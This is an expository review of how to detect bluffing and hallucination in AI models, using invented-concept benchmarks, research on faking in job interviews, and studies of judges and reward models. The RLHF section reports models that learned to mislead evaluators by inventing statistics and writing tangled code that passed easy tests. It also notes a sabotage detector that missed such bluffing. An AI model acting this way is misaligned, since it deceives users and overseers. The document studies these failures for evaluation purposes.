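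Language models can do very well on the original questionnaire. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave it to GPT-3.5 twice to try to measure the model's tendency to hallucinate. GPT-3.5 had a perfect score both times, and Speed dropped the questionnaire. But the model still made false statements. In another part of the study, it insisted that a puzzle about three playing cards did not involve a queen, although the puzzle mentioned one.

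The perfect scores may mean only that the foils were too easy. Most of the real items come from a published list of things an educated American should know, so they appear often in models' training text, and the foils should look unfamiliar by comparison. The training data may also have included the questionnaire itself, since the 2003 article prints a sample page. Speed thought such contamination was unlikely to matter much because many of the study's tests are hard to find.

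In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether made-up items (foils) could expose applicants who let ChatGPT answer for them. Each of two experiments compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than people. Coaching lowered its overclaiming bias but hardly changed its score on an impression-management scale.

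A change in instructions can therefore make a model look more modest without changing what it knows. Warnings also reduce overclaiming in people, so the effect is not unique to ChatGPT. Evaluators should use identical instructions when comparing models and report d′ alongside c to see whether a more cautious model has also become better at telling real items from foils.

### Sixty thousand invented concepts

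*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger and harder test. Its 62,411 foils include 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. A program makes the terms by splicing and swapping words. For example, it joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". It makes names by attaching a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner" or the supposed conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

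The program produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They found 31,001, or 28%, and discarded them. More than 5,500 of these appeared over 1,000 times each, so a test writer who makes up a technical phrase has a fair chance of producing a real one. The researchers then removed some names that used the same patterns too often, which left the final 62,411.

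Two English speakers rated a small sample of the foils alongside rare real concepts. They found the foils about as plausible as the real concepts, but the invented names sounded more generic than real ones, which could help a model recognise them. The raters barely agreed on which technical terms were plausible, so the plausibility check is weak for those terms.

Each model answers four basic kinds of question about a concept:

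- Does it exist?
- What does it mean?
- When did it originate or happen?
- Where did it originate or happen?

Some terms also have questions about the origin of the name, its uses and related concepts. Only the first kind of question leaves open whether the concept is real. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses doubt, asks for context, suggests a different term or openly guesses from the parts of the name. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do none of these.

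Jung and Gonen tested 23 models and ran six of them, small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the full set. On average, these six treated 16.2% of the foils as real when asked whether they existed and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Averaging the models' published rates gives about 22% for questions about dates and 29% for places. Gemma 3 12B raises all four averages. Without it, the rates for existence and meaning would be about 10% and 23%.

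The researchers conclude that models are more likely to invent information when a question presupposes that the concept exists. This is plausible, but some foils have an obvious meaning even though nobody uses them. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the examples, would naturally mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that says so without a caveat counts as hallucinating, although it has largely inferred the meaning from the words. This may account for part of the difference and could also explain why the core models did worse on meanings than on dates, since nobody can work out a date from a name.

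The most advanced models in the study were four versions of Google's Gemini. The table compares them with three open models on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 9% | 19% |
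| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3 8B seem about equally reliable when asked only whether the terms exist, but when asked what the terms mean, Gemini explained 42% of them and Qwen 9%. The newest Gemini in the study did worse than version 3.5 on nearly every kind of question. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these figures may not describe the company's current models. The study includes no Claude model, and its only OpenAI model is GPT-OSS 20B, a small open one.

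In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as model size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Training for a specialist field also had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. But a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

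An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstaining and found false information in 11 of them. The benchmark counts a reply as a success even when, for example, Mistral 7B says that an invented "Delta Air train crash" is not widely known and then describes a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

### Why a test also needs real concepts

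As on AA-Omniscience, a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question. The hallucination rate on foils is F in the terms used earlier, and an evaluator also needs H, the share of real items a model claims to know, to calculate d′ or c. Suppose one model answers questions about 9% of foils and 50% of real concepts, and another about 33% of foils and 95% of real concepts. The first has the lower hallucination rate, but its d′ is 1.34, compared with 2.08 for the second. The second model is better at distinguishing real concepts from foils, and its hallucination rate is higher because it has a lower cut-off for answering.

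Jung and Gonen therefore also asked seven of the models, plus OLMo-7B, about real concepts that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most of the models abstained much more on foils than on real concepts. But the three core models with the best results on foils, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so part of their apparent honesty was general caution.

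A model that abstains on a question about a real concept may still understand the concept. Many concepts have no date or place, so a model may decline to say where a chemical process "took place" even though it knows what the process is. When models abstained on common concepts, they often accepted that the concept was real and objected only to the question. Questions about whether a concept exists and what it means therefore give a fairer estimate of H than questions about dates and places.

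An evaluator can also check whether a model's claim to know a real item is true, which the human questionnaire does not do. Paulhus and colleagues count any claimed familiarity with a real item as a hit, even if the person has confused it with something else. With a model, the evaluator can ask for an explanation of the item and compare it with a reference work. A wrong explanation of a real concept is a bluff, just as any explanation of a foil is.

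### How foils can mislead the evaluator

The search in Dolma cannot prove that a concept doesn't exist, because Dolma's contents end in 2023 and the search misses concepts that people normally spell or phrase differently. When Jung and Gonen had Gemini check 2,260 foils with a web search, it flagged 104 (4.6%) as real. In a separate check, they found variants of 156 foils (6.9%) in Dolma, though some variants meant something else. Removing the doubtful foils changed no model's rate on any type of question by more than 1.7 percentage points.

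So a few real items do little harm in a test with thousands of foils, but in a test with 30, each one can add more than three percentage points to the false-alarm rate. They do the most harm when an evaluator treats a single claim as proof of bluffing. For a small test in a specialist field, having experts check each foil, as Levashina and colleagues did, and searching for variants as well as the exact phrase would be safer.

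The opposite mistake is to make the foils too obvious. Helmholtz HZI's *Hallucination Detection Process* asks models how much they know about made-up species of bacteria, such as *Pseudobacterium imaginarius*. Anyone who recognises the Latin for "imaginary" can tell that this species is made up, so a model that rejects the name may still accept a more convincing one. In one version of the question, the model can only choose between limited, moderate and extensive knowledge. There is no "not applicable" option, so even the lowest answer claims some knowledge of the species.

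Foils also become less useful once a benchmark is public, because its invented terms can enter the training data of later models, perhaps in articles that identify them as invented. A model could then reject those terms from memory and still explain new ones as if they were real. Jung and Gonen plan to release their program so that others can generate fresh foils. These would also allow a test for leakage. If a model rejects published foils far more often than unpublished ones made in the same way, it has probably learned the published ones.

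Web search creates a similar difficulty. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search the web before answering are often better at abstaining on foils, probably because the search finds nothing. This helps users, but the test then measures the model and the search engine together. The result may not hold in a hospital or government office that does not allow web access, or for a rare subject where a search finds a few unhelpful pages.

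A model might also learn what foils look like. The benchmark's foils are made in a few ways, and a developer could train a model to reject odd blends such as "entermolecule". Models already seem to respond to such cues, since they hallucinated somewhat more often on foils that sounded natural or closely resembled a real concept. Such a trained model could score very well on foils and still invent facts about the real but obscure subjects that users actually ask about.

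Jung and Gonen argue that foils are a good substitute for rare concepts, which they define as those that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for foils correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. This shows that conditions that make models cautious about foils also make them cautious about rare concepts. But it doesn't show how often the models' answers about rare concepts were right, and none of the models had been trained to score better on foils, which could break this correlation.

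To guard against this, an evaluator can pair each foil with a rare real concept of the same form, for example two drug reactions or two regional elections, and ask the same questions about both. Odd wording is then a weaker clue that a concept is invented. The evaluator marks each answer about the real concepts as right, wrong or an abstention. If training cuts the share of foils a model claims to know from 40% to 5%, but the model still gives wrong answers about 35% of the rare concepts, it has learned to recognise foils and still bluffs about real subjects. If the wrong answers become abstentions and the right answers remain, the model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

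## Why human and automated judges reward polish

In most interviews and conversational evaluations, the evaluator often can't check an answer on the spot and has to judge it partly by how it sounds. Questions about a term the evaluator invented are an exception, because any claim to recognise the term is false. For other questions, polish can affect the rating at several points. The candidate chooses what to mention and how confidently to say it, while the judge chooses which claims to check and may have formed an opinion before the first answer. If developers then train a model on the ratings, it learns to produce whatever the judges reward.

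### What applicants gain by presenting themselves well

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) pooled studies of how job candidates present themselves. Impression management, such as self-promotion and flattery, correlated 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of later job performance, according to Peck and Levashina's summary in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (2017). Of two candidates picked at random, the one who did more impression management would get the higher interview rating about 66% of the time, but the higher performance rating only about 55% of the time. The effect on interview ratings was especially strong in unstructured interviews.

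Even the 0.15 may overstate the benefit to the work itself. In a meta-analysis of 18 articles, Peck and Levashina found that self-promotion and similar tactics work better in interviews than on the job, while ingratiation works better on the job. A supervisor has months of evidence about an employee's competence, so boasting adds little, but flattery can still raise a performance rating.

These correlations combine honest and dishonest tactics. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) looked only at deliberate distortion. They asked US undergraduates who had recently had job interviews to report anonymously how far they had exaggerated past responsibilities, claimed skills they lacked, hidden problems in earlier jobs or pretended to share the interviewer's views. Over 90% admitted some faking, and between 28% and 75% admitted behaviour closer to lying.

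These shares include people who faked only a little. The scale ran from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"). In one group of 260 students, average answers to questions about inventing or borrowing experience ranged from 1.35 to 2.20. Faking was very common in these samples, but serious invention was usually limited. The students may differ from older applicants, who have more real experience to describe.

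It is less clear that lying helps candidates. In a sample of 85 students, Levashina and Campion found that those who invented more were more likely to get a second interview or a job offer. For a student with a typical interview history, inventing "to a little extent" raised the estimated chance from 31% to 77%, but they warn that other factors could change these estimates. *The Relation Between Deceptive Impression Management and Employment Interview Ratings* (Ho, Powell and Stanley, 2021) pooled the research on deceptive tactics alone and found almost no relationship with interview ratings on average.

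That average may hide large differences between applicants, since some people lie better than others. Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, found that deceptive tactics raised ratings directly but also lowered them by making answers less plausible, while honest tactics made answers more plausible. Much of the polish that interviewers reward is therefore probably honest, but their ratings can still mislead because self-promotion affects ratings far more than it affects job performance.

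### Whether interviewers notice

Interviewers are poor at telling which applicants are bluffing. *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* (2015) describes five experiments with 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers, who often failed to identify the tactics applicants were using. They recognised honest tactics more easily than deceptive ones, and experience made no difference. Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020), in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews*, conclude that detecting faking "seems hardly possible".

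An interviewer who marks down everyone who seems to be bluffing will penalise some honest candidates and miss some bluffers. Interviewers may also be unaware of these errors, because they may wrongly believe they can tell when an applicant is bluffing, as Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) warn in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*.

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether interviewers would notice if the answers contained no information. It asked 76 students to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one semester. One group could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and got truthful replies. A second group followed the same rule, but halfway through, the interviewee secretly began answering at random. A third group could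 ask anything and got normal replies.

The interviewee based each random answer on the first letters of the question's last two words. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. "Do you like morning classes?" would get a yes, and "Do you study at night?" a no. If a share p of these words starts with a letter from the first half, the chance of a yes is p² + (1 − p)², which is closer to one half than p is. If p is 0.6, for example, the chance of a yes is 0.52.

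Some interviewees worried that the conversation would break down, but it never did. Afterwards, the interviewers rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed with two statements.

| Interview | "Able to infer a lot about this person" | Got valuable information | Correlation of predictions with actual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, two-option questions | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Random answers after the break | 2.85 | 3.31 | 0.42 |
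| Truthful, open questions | 2.80 | 3.12 | 0.29 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Interviewers who got random answers felt as well informed as the others. Dana and colleagues attribute this to *sensemaking*, in which people fit almost anything a candidate says into a coherent story.

The interviews also seem to have made predictions worse, apparently by distracting people from the most useful fact they had, the student's earlier grade average. Across all three groups, predictions made after interviews had a correlation of 0.31 with actual grades. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, from background information alone, the correlation was 0.61. In both cases they knew the earlier average, which on its own had a correlation of 0.65.

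The experiment is limited because the random group's answers were genuine for the first ten minutes, the interviewers were not professionals, and there were only seven semester averages to predict. Still, someone who has good test results for an AI model should be wary of adjusting them after a pleasant chat with it, because an evaluator can form a coherent story much more easily from a fluent model's answers than from random ones.

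### Training models on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people mistake polish for accuracy, this process can make the language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

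In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small open models that are now very old. The first chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it with a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. The second model wrote programs. Since there were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, the researchers simulated them. A pilot study had shown that people tend to check a program with a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests available.

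They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often these evaluators were wrong and how often they accepted an incorrect output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Incorrect outputs accepted |
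|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated verdicts | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' accuracy barely changed. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, these figures would mean that evaluators approved roughly 8 to 14 more incorrect outputs per 100. They would also have approved about 5 fewer correct ones in the first case and about as many as before in the other two. The training therefore raised approval almost entirely for wrong answers.

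After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence became more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments for wrong answers were also self-contradictory less often. The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on running tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

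The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. A detector for deliberate deception may therefore miss bluffing that training has produced by accident.

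The readers had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give an error rate of 50%. The readers did only slightly better than that before the training and, in the first case, worse than that afterwards. They could hardly have checked most arguments against the whole passage, so the experiment mainly shows how persuasive the models were to people who had little else to judge by.

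The programmers had ten minutes, could run the code and earned more for correct verdicts. Their error rate still rose, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the study included only ten programmers, and the reward came from a simulation of human judgement. It does not show how often experts with enough time would make the same mistakes, or to what extent today's training methods have this effect.

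### Judging a model by its reputation

A judge's expectations can also affect the rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read a web page about the AI model they would supposedly be using, then work on three tasks with a model that was often a different one from the same family. The study used three GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, ranked as bottom, middle and top within each family. The researchers paired every description with every model in the same family, so the description was accurate for a third of the participants, oversold the model for a third, and undersold it for a third.

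The participants used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before they started, those with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those with an undersold one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed by 0.43 standard deviations. After three tasks, both gaps had narrowed but not closed.

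The remaining gap is striking because participants in the oversold group gave higher ratings even though they were using weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because nobody can oversell the top model or undersell the bottom one.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, as scored by GPT-5 against fixed criteria (standardised coefficient 0.14, not significant). A better model did lead to better work (0.44). On the phrase-writing task, people with oversold models sent more messages, and shorter ones. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but weaker models may have needed more attempts.

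They conclude that users' ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. The quality of the finished work did not predict how much people's impressions changed (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two rating scales), but whether the model had met their expectations did (0.47 and 0.50). However, someone who expects a strong model and gets a strong result has no reason to change their mind, so good work need not raise the rating. The quality scores were also noisy, with a correlation of only about 0.30 between human raters' scores for the same work, and such noise hides real relationships.

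The simplest remedy is to hide the model's name. Chatbot Arena already does this until the user has voted, so the finding applies more directly to product reviews, staff surveys and trials in which people know which model they are using. Hiding the name is only a partial solution, because some users can recognise a model by its style, and the style itself can still influence their judgments.

### Style in public rankings and automated judges

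Polish can influence preference rankings because a vote combines everything the user liked about an answer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also report that when Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a reward based on users' votes on a question-and-answer website, its answers became longer and worse.

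Rankings usually turn votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength, s, and predicts the winner from the difference. An analyst can control for style by adding a term for it:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers, and β is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, x could be the difference between the two word counts, divided by their sum. The analyst estimates β from all the votes, using the fact that the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. Chatbot Arena introduced this kind of control for length and formatting in 2024.

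Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, and its answers average 600 words to B's 400. Then x is 0.2. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a total of about 0.41 inside the inner brackets. If β is 1.5, length accounts for 0.30 of that total, leaving 0.11 for the difference in strength. If their answers were equally long, A's expected win rate would be only about 53%.

This correction can remove too much. If voters prefer a longer answer because it covers an exception or shows its working, the formula still counts that real improvement as an effect of length. The correction can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for measured features. Counting words, headings and bullet points would not reveal the invented statistics that fooled the evaluator in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A confident tone is also hard to adjust for, because tone is harder to measure than length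 and a confident sentence can be shorter than a careful one.

Many evaluations replace the voter with a model judge, which reads an answer and scores it, often against a list of criteria. Researchers commonly validate such a judge by checking whether it agrees with people, but a judge can agree with people because it makes the same mistakes. In the programming experiment, the simulated verdicts of one evaluator had a correlation of 0.63 with those of another. The verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easy tests, but only 0.49 with whether it was actually correct. Validation by agreement with the evaluators would therefore rate the two easy tests above a perfect check of correctness.

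Morabito and colleagues validated GPT-5 in a similar way. Its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.301 and 0.298. But the correlation between GPT-5's scores and human ratings was 0.483 for work done with Claude models and 0.179 for work done with GPT models, and the latter was not significant. A preference for the style of its own model family could explain this difference, but so could chance or differences between the two sets of work. The lower correlation also does not show that GPT-5 scored work done with GPT models too high.

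An evaluator can test this more directly by varying accuracy and style separately. The evaluator takes a set of correct answers, makes a copy of each with one important error, and writes every version in both a plain and a polished style. The judge then scores the four versions of each answer one at a time. The invented figures below show what the evaluator should look for.

| | Plain style | Polished style | Gain from polish |
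|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Answer with an error | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap | 4 | 2 | |

Here, polish adds more to the wrong answer's score than to the right one's, which halves the gap between them. If it added one point to both, the judge would still separate right from wrong equally well, and the evaluator could correct for the bonus. No general adjustment for style would restore the gap, because the judge has become worse at noticing the error. The evaluator would need a judge that can check the facts, for example by consulting a reference answer or running the code. Repeating the test with answers of the same length but different levels of expressed confidence would show whether tone alone has an effect.

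### When presentation deserves credit

Some of the polish that judges reward is useful. A correct report that nobody can follow has little value, and a sales message has to persuade its reader. An employer who ignored presentation entirely in an interview might overlook people who explain things well, a skill many jobs require.

Research on applicants gives this argument some support. In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) compared interviews in which people answered honestly with interviews in which they answered as applicants. The honest answers better predicted *contextual performance* (helping and cooperating beyond one's formal duties), while the applicant-style answers better predicted academic performance, possibly because faking well takes some general ability, as it did on Geiger and colleagues' questionnaires. Melchers and colleagues also report that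 faking does not consistently make interviews less valid.

Polish is weaker evidence of ability in a language model than in a person. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained a rhyme scheme that it could not use. A judge should therefore credit a model's presentation for how much it helps the reader, and not treat it as a sign that the content is right.

In the programming experiment, the clearer programs were easier to check, so evaluators found their errors and rejected them. They more often missed the errors in the tangled programs. Their verdicts of right or wrong therefore favoured the tangled programs, whereas a judge who gave credit for readability would have favoured the clearer ones. Clarity deserves credit when it helps the reader find mistakes or use the result, but confident wording and impressive statistics deserve it only if they are accurate.

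In practice, this means scoring correctness and presentation separately, preferably with different judges, and deciding beforehand how much each counts for the job. Fixed questions and rating scales make this easier, as does checking finished work instead of descriptions of it. For a medical summary, an evaluator might give no marks for presentation unless the doses are right. For the sales message, tone could count for half the score, provided the message contains no invented qualifications. Evaluators should score expressed confidence as part of correctness, because readers will act on it. A model should get credit for saying "certainly" only if it is right more often when it says that than when it says "probably".

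## Structured interviews and follow-up questions

Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) listed 15 features that make an interview structured, such as fixed questions and rating scales. Seven cover what interviewers ask, and eight cover how they evaluate the answers. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) used this list to review later research. The 104 interviews they examined had about six of the features on average, and the combination varied from study to study. A finding that structured interviews work therefore rarely shows which feature is responsible.

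Interview structure as a whole reduces the benefit of impression management but does not remove it. In the meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, what applicants said to impress the interviewer correlated 0.27 with ratings in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal behaviour, such as smiling, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.30. When Levashina and colleagues pooled studies of interviews with at least some structure, self-promotion still correlated 0.26 with ratings.

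### What each part of the structure prevents

An employer bases the questions on a *job analysis*, a study of what the work requires. This makes it harder for a candidate to earn credit for impressive but irrelevant qualities. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) pooled 245 validity coefficients covering 86,311 people in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*. Situational interviews, which ask about hypothetical work situations, predicted performance best, followed by other job-related interviews and then by psychologists' interviews about traits such as dependability. This suggests that job-related content helps, but all the situational interviews were structured and most of the psychologists' interviews were not, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of content.

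Asking everyone the same questions stops candidates from steering the conversation towards their strengths. Levashina and Campion (2006), in *Faking in the Employment Interview*, cite two studies in which successful applicants dominated the conversation, for example by changing the subject or expanding on an earlier answer. But a small, fixed set of questions leaks easily. Applicants post interview questions on websites, and benchmark questions can enter a language model's training data.

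Interviewers can ask what a candidate did in a past situation or what they would do in a hypothetical one. Past behaviour should be harder to bluff about because other people saw it and an employer can check. In Levashina and Campion's mock-interview experiment with 151 students, self-reported faking was somewhat lower for past-behaviour questions (1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5) than for hypothetical ones (1.83). The difference came mainly from exaggeration and flattery. Students invented experience about equally often in both kinds of interview (1.36 and 1.41).

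Past-behaviour questions also predict performance slightly better. Levashina and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which these questions had an average uncorrected coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for hypothetical questions. They still recommend using both, because hypothetical questions mostly measure job knowledge or mental ability, while past-behaviour questions mostly measure experience. In one of the meta-analyses, coefficients for both kinds of question were about 0.10 lower in predictive studies than in concurrent ones. Faking by applicants may partly explain this difference, as may range restriction and the advantage current employees have in answering questions about a job they already do.

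An *anchored rating scale* describes what an answer must contain to earn each score, so an answer that only sounds good should not score highly. Taylor and Small (2002) pooled 19 studies of past-behaviour interviews and found an average coefficient of 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without. Agreement between raters was only slightly higher with the scales, at 0.77 compared with 0.73. That improvement alone would raise a coefficient of 0.26 to about 0.27, so the rest of the difference must have another cause. Anchors may direct raters' attention to job-related content, but employers who use them may also design better interviews in other ways.

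Using several raters reduces the effect of one who is easily charmed or misses a contradiction. In an earlier meta-analysis that McDaniel and colleagues describe, unstructured interviews had an average coefficient of 0.21 with a panel and 0.11 with a single interviewer. For structured interviews, the averages were 0.33 with a panel and 0.35 with a single interviewer, so a panel added nothing. Raters on a panel also hear the same answers, so they may agree because the same bluff fooled them all. The same is true of several model judges reading one transcript. Separate interviews with different questions would give more independent evidence.

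Finally, an employer can combine the ratings mechanically, with a formula chosen in advance, such as an average. This prevents a good overall impression from raising the score of a candidate whose individual answers were poor, but it cannot correct individual ratings that were already too generous. Only 11% of the interviews in the 2014 review were scored this way. The experiment by Dana and colleagues offers indirect support, since students' earlier grades alone predicted their later grades much better than interviewers' overall judgements did.

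These features mean that applicants gain less from bluffing, but there is less evidence that employers can reduce bluffing itself. According to Melchers and colleagues, research on how particular features affect faking is limited. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments on countermeasures in selection interviews, none of which reduced faking or the intention to fake.

### The dispute over follow-up questions

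Campion, Palmer and Campion treat limits on follow-up questions as part of interview structure, because an interviewer who can ask anything gives each candidate a different test. In a 1969 study, Schwab and Heneman found that interviewers agreed with each other more when they could not ask follow-ups. Still, many employers and consultants value follow-ups for clarifying and checking answers. Follow-ups may also be needed to get an answer worth rating. *Encouraging the production of narrative responses to past-behaviour interview questions* (Brosy, Bangerter and Ribeiro) found that only half of the responses to past-behaviour questions in real selection interviews were stories about a past situation.

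Follow-up questions might also expose bluffing, since a bluffer should soon run out of detail. *Faking in the Employment Interview* proposes that banning follow-ups would make faking easier. It draws on research showing that liars avoid committing themselves and tend to give short, overgeneralised answers.

The experiment with 151 students tested this prediction and found the opposite. Each student answered 14 questions, ten of them about either past behaviour or hypothetical situations. In two of the four interview types, the interviewer asked at least one standard follow-up after each question, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" Afterwards, the students reported anonymously how much they had faked. The table shows the averages on the scale from 1 to 5.

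| Type of question | No follow-ups | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Hypothetical situation | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Overall, follow-up questions raised faking from 1.52 to 1.91, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They increased every kind of faking that Levashina and Campion measured, including outright invention. In informal conversations afterwards, students said they had taken the follow-ups as hints about what mattered to the interviewer, not as checks.

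The students were practising for real interviews and had no job at stake. Follow-ups also made them talk more, which gave them more chances to fake. Most importantly, the experiment measured how much the students faked, not how accurate the interviewers' ratings were. A follow-up that leads a candidate to invent more could still help the interviewer if the extra invention makes the faking easier to detect.

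Hagemeister and Venz (2009), in *Do people when probed in employment interviews really fake more?*, looked for the reasons behind this result. They gave 30 people mock interviews, with follow-ups for only one group, and then asked everyone how having or not having follow-ups had affected them. The researchers counted 145 remarks suggesting that follow-ups encourage faking and 69 suggesting that they discourage it. Some people had begun to fake when a follow-up came, and others had kept faking to stay consistent with a story they had started. But some had stayed honest because they expected a follow-up. For each kind of remark, 27 of the 30 people made at least one, so at least 24 of them described effects in both directions.

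These follow-ups were fairly specific questions about what the task was, what the person did and what resulted. Specific questions therefore do not necessarily prevent faking, especially if the candidate knows that nobody will check the answers. The number of remarks is a poor measure of how strong each effect was. The group with follow-ups showed only a tendency towards more faking.

Other evidence favours asking for detail. Levashina and colleagues cite two studies in which applicants faked less on biographical questionnaires when they had to elaborate on their answers. They suggest making a question harder ("What would you do if this didn't work?"), asking who can confirm a claim, or asking for numbers. They expect these follow-ups to reduce faking, but had no direct test of this in interviews. In the meantime, they recommend neutral follow-ups, planned in advance and used equally for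 all candidates.

In research on opinion surveys, pressing people who said "don't know" led them to guess. This is a particular concern with language models, which often guess even when they aren't pressed. An evaluator who responds to an abstention with "What is your best estimate?" may create the bluff the test was supposed to detect. It is therefore safer to score the first answer before asking anything else, and to report later answers separately.

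### A language model as the interviewer

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, automated this kind of questioning, with one language model interviewing another. The process has four steps:

1. The interviewer rewrites questions from an existing benchmark, so that a candidate cannot rely on memorised answers. All candidates get the same rewritten questions.
2. The candidate answers. If the interviewer finds a mistake, it gives feedback without revealing the right answer, and the candidate tries again.
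3. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, for example about how the candidate reached its answer, about a missing fact or about a changed condition.
4. The system produces a report with scores for each attempt and for the follow-ups, examples of typical errors, and a summary of strengths and weaknesses.

The researchers used GPT-4o to interview six models that are now very old, including another copy of GPT-4o. The table shows the share of 500 mathematics problems each model solved.

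| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen-Math | 45% | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 25% | 44% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 14% | 9% | 22% | 35% |

All six models did worse on the rewritten questions. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the interviewer marked the reasoning as well as the final answer, and the rewritten questions may have been harder.

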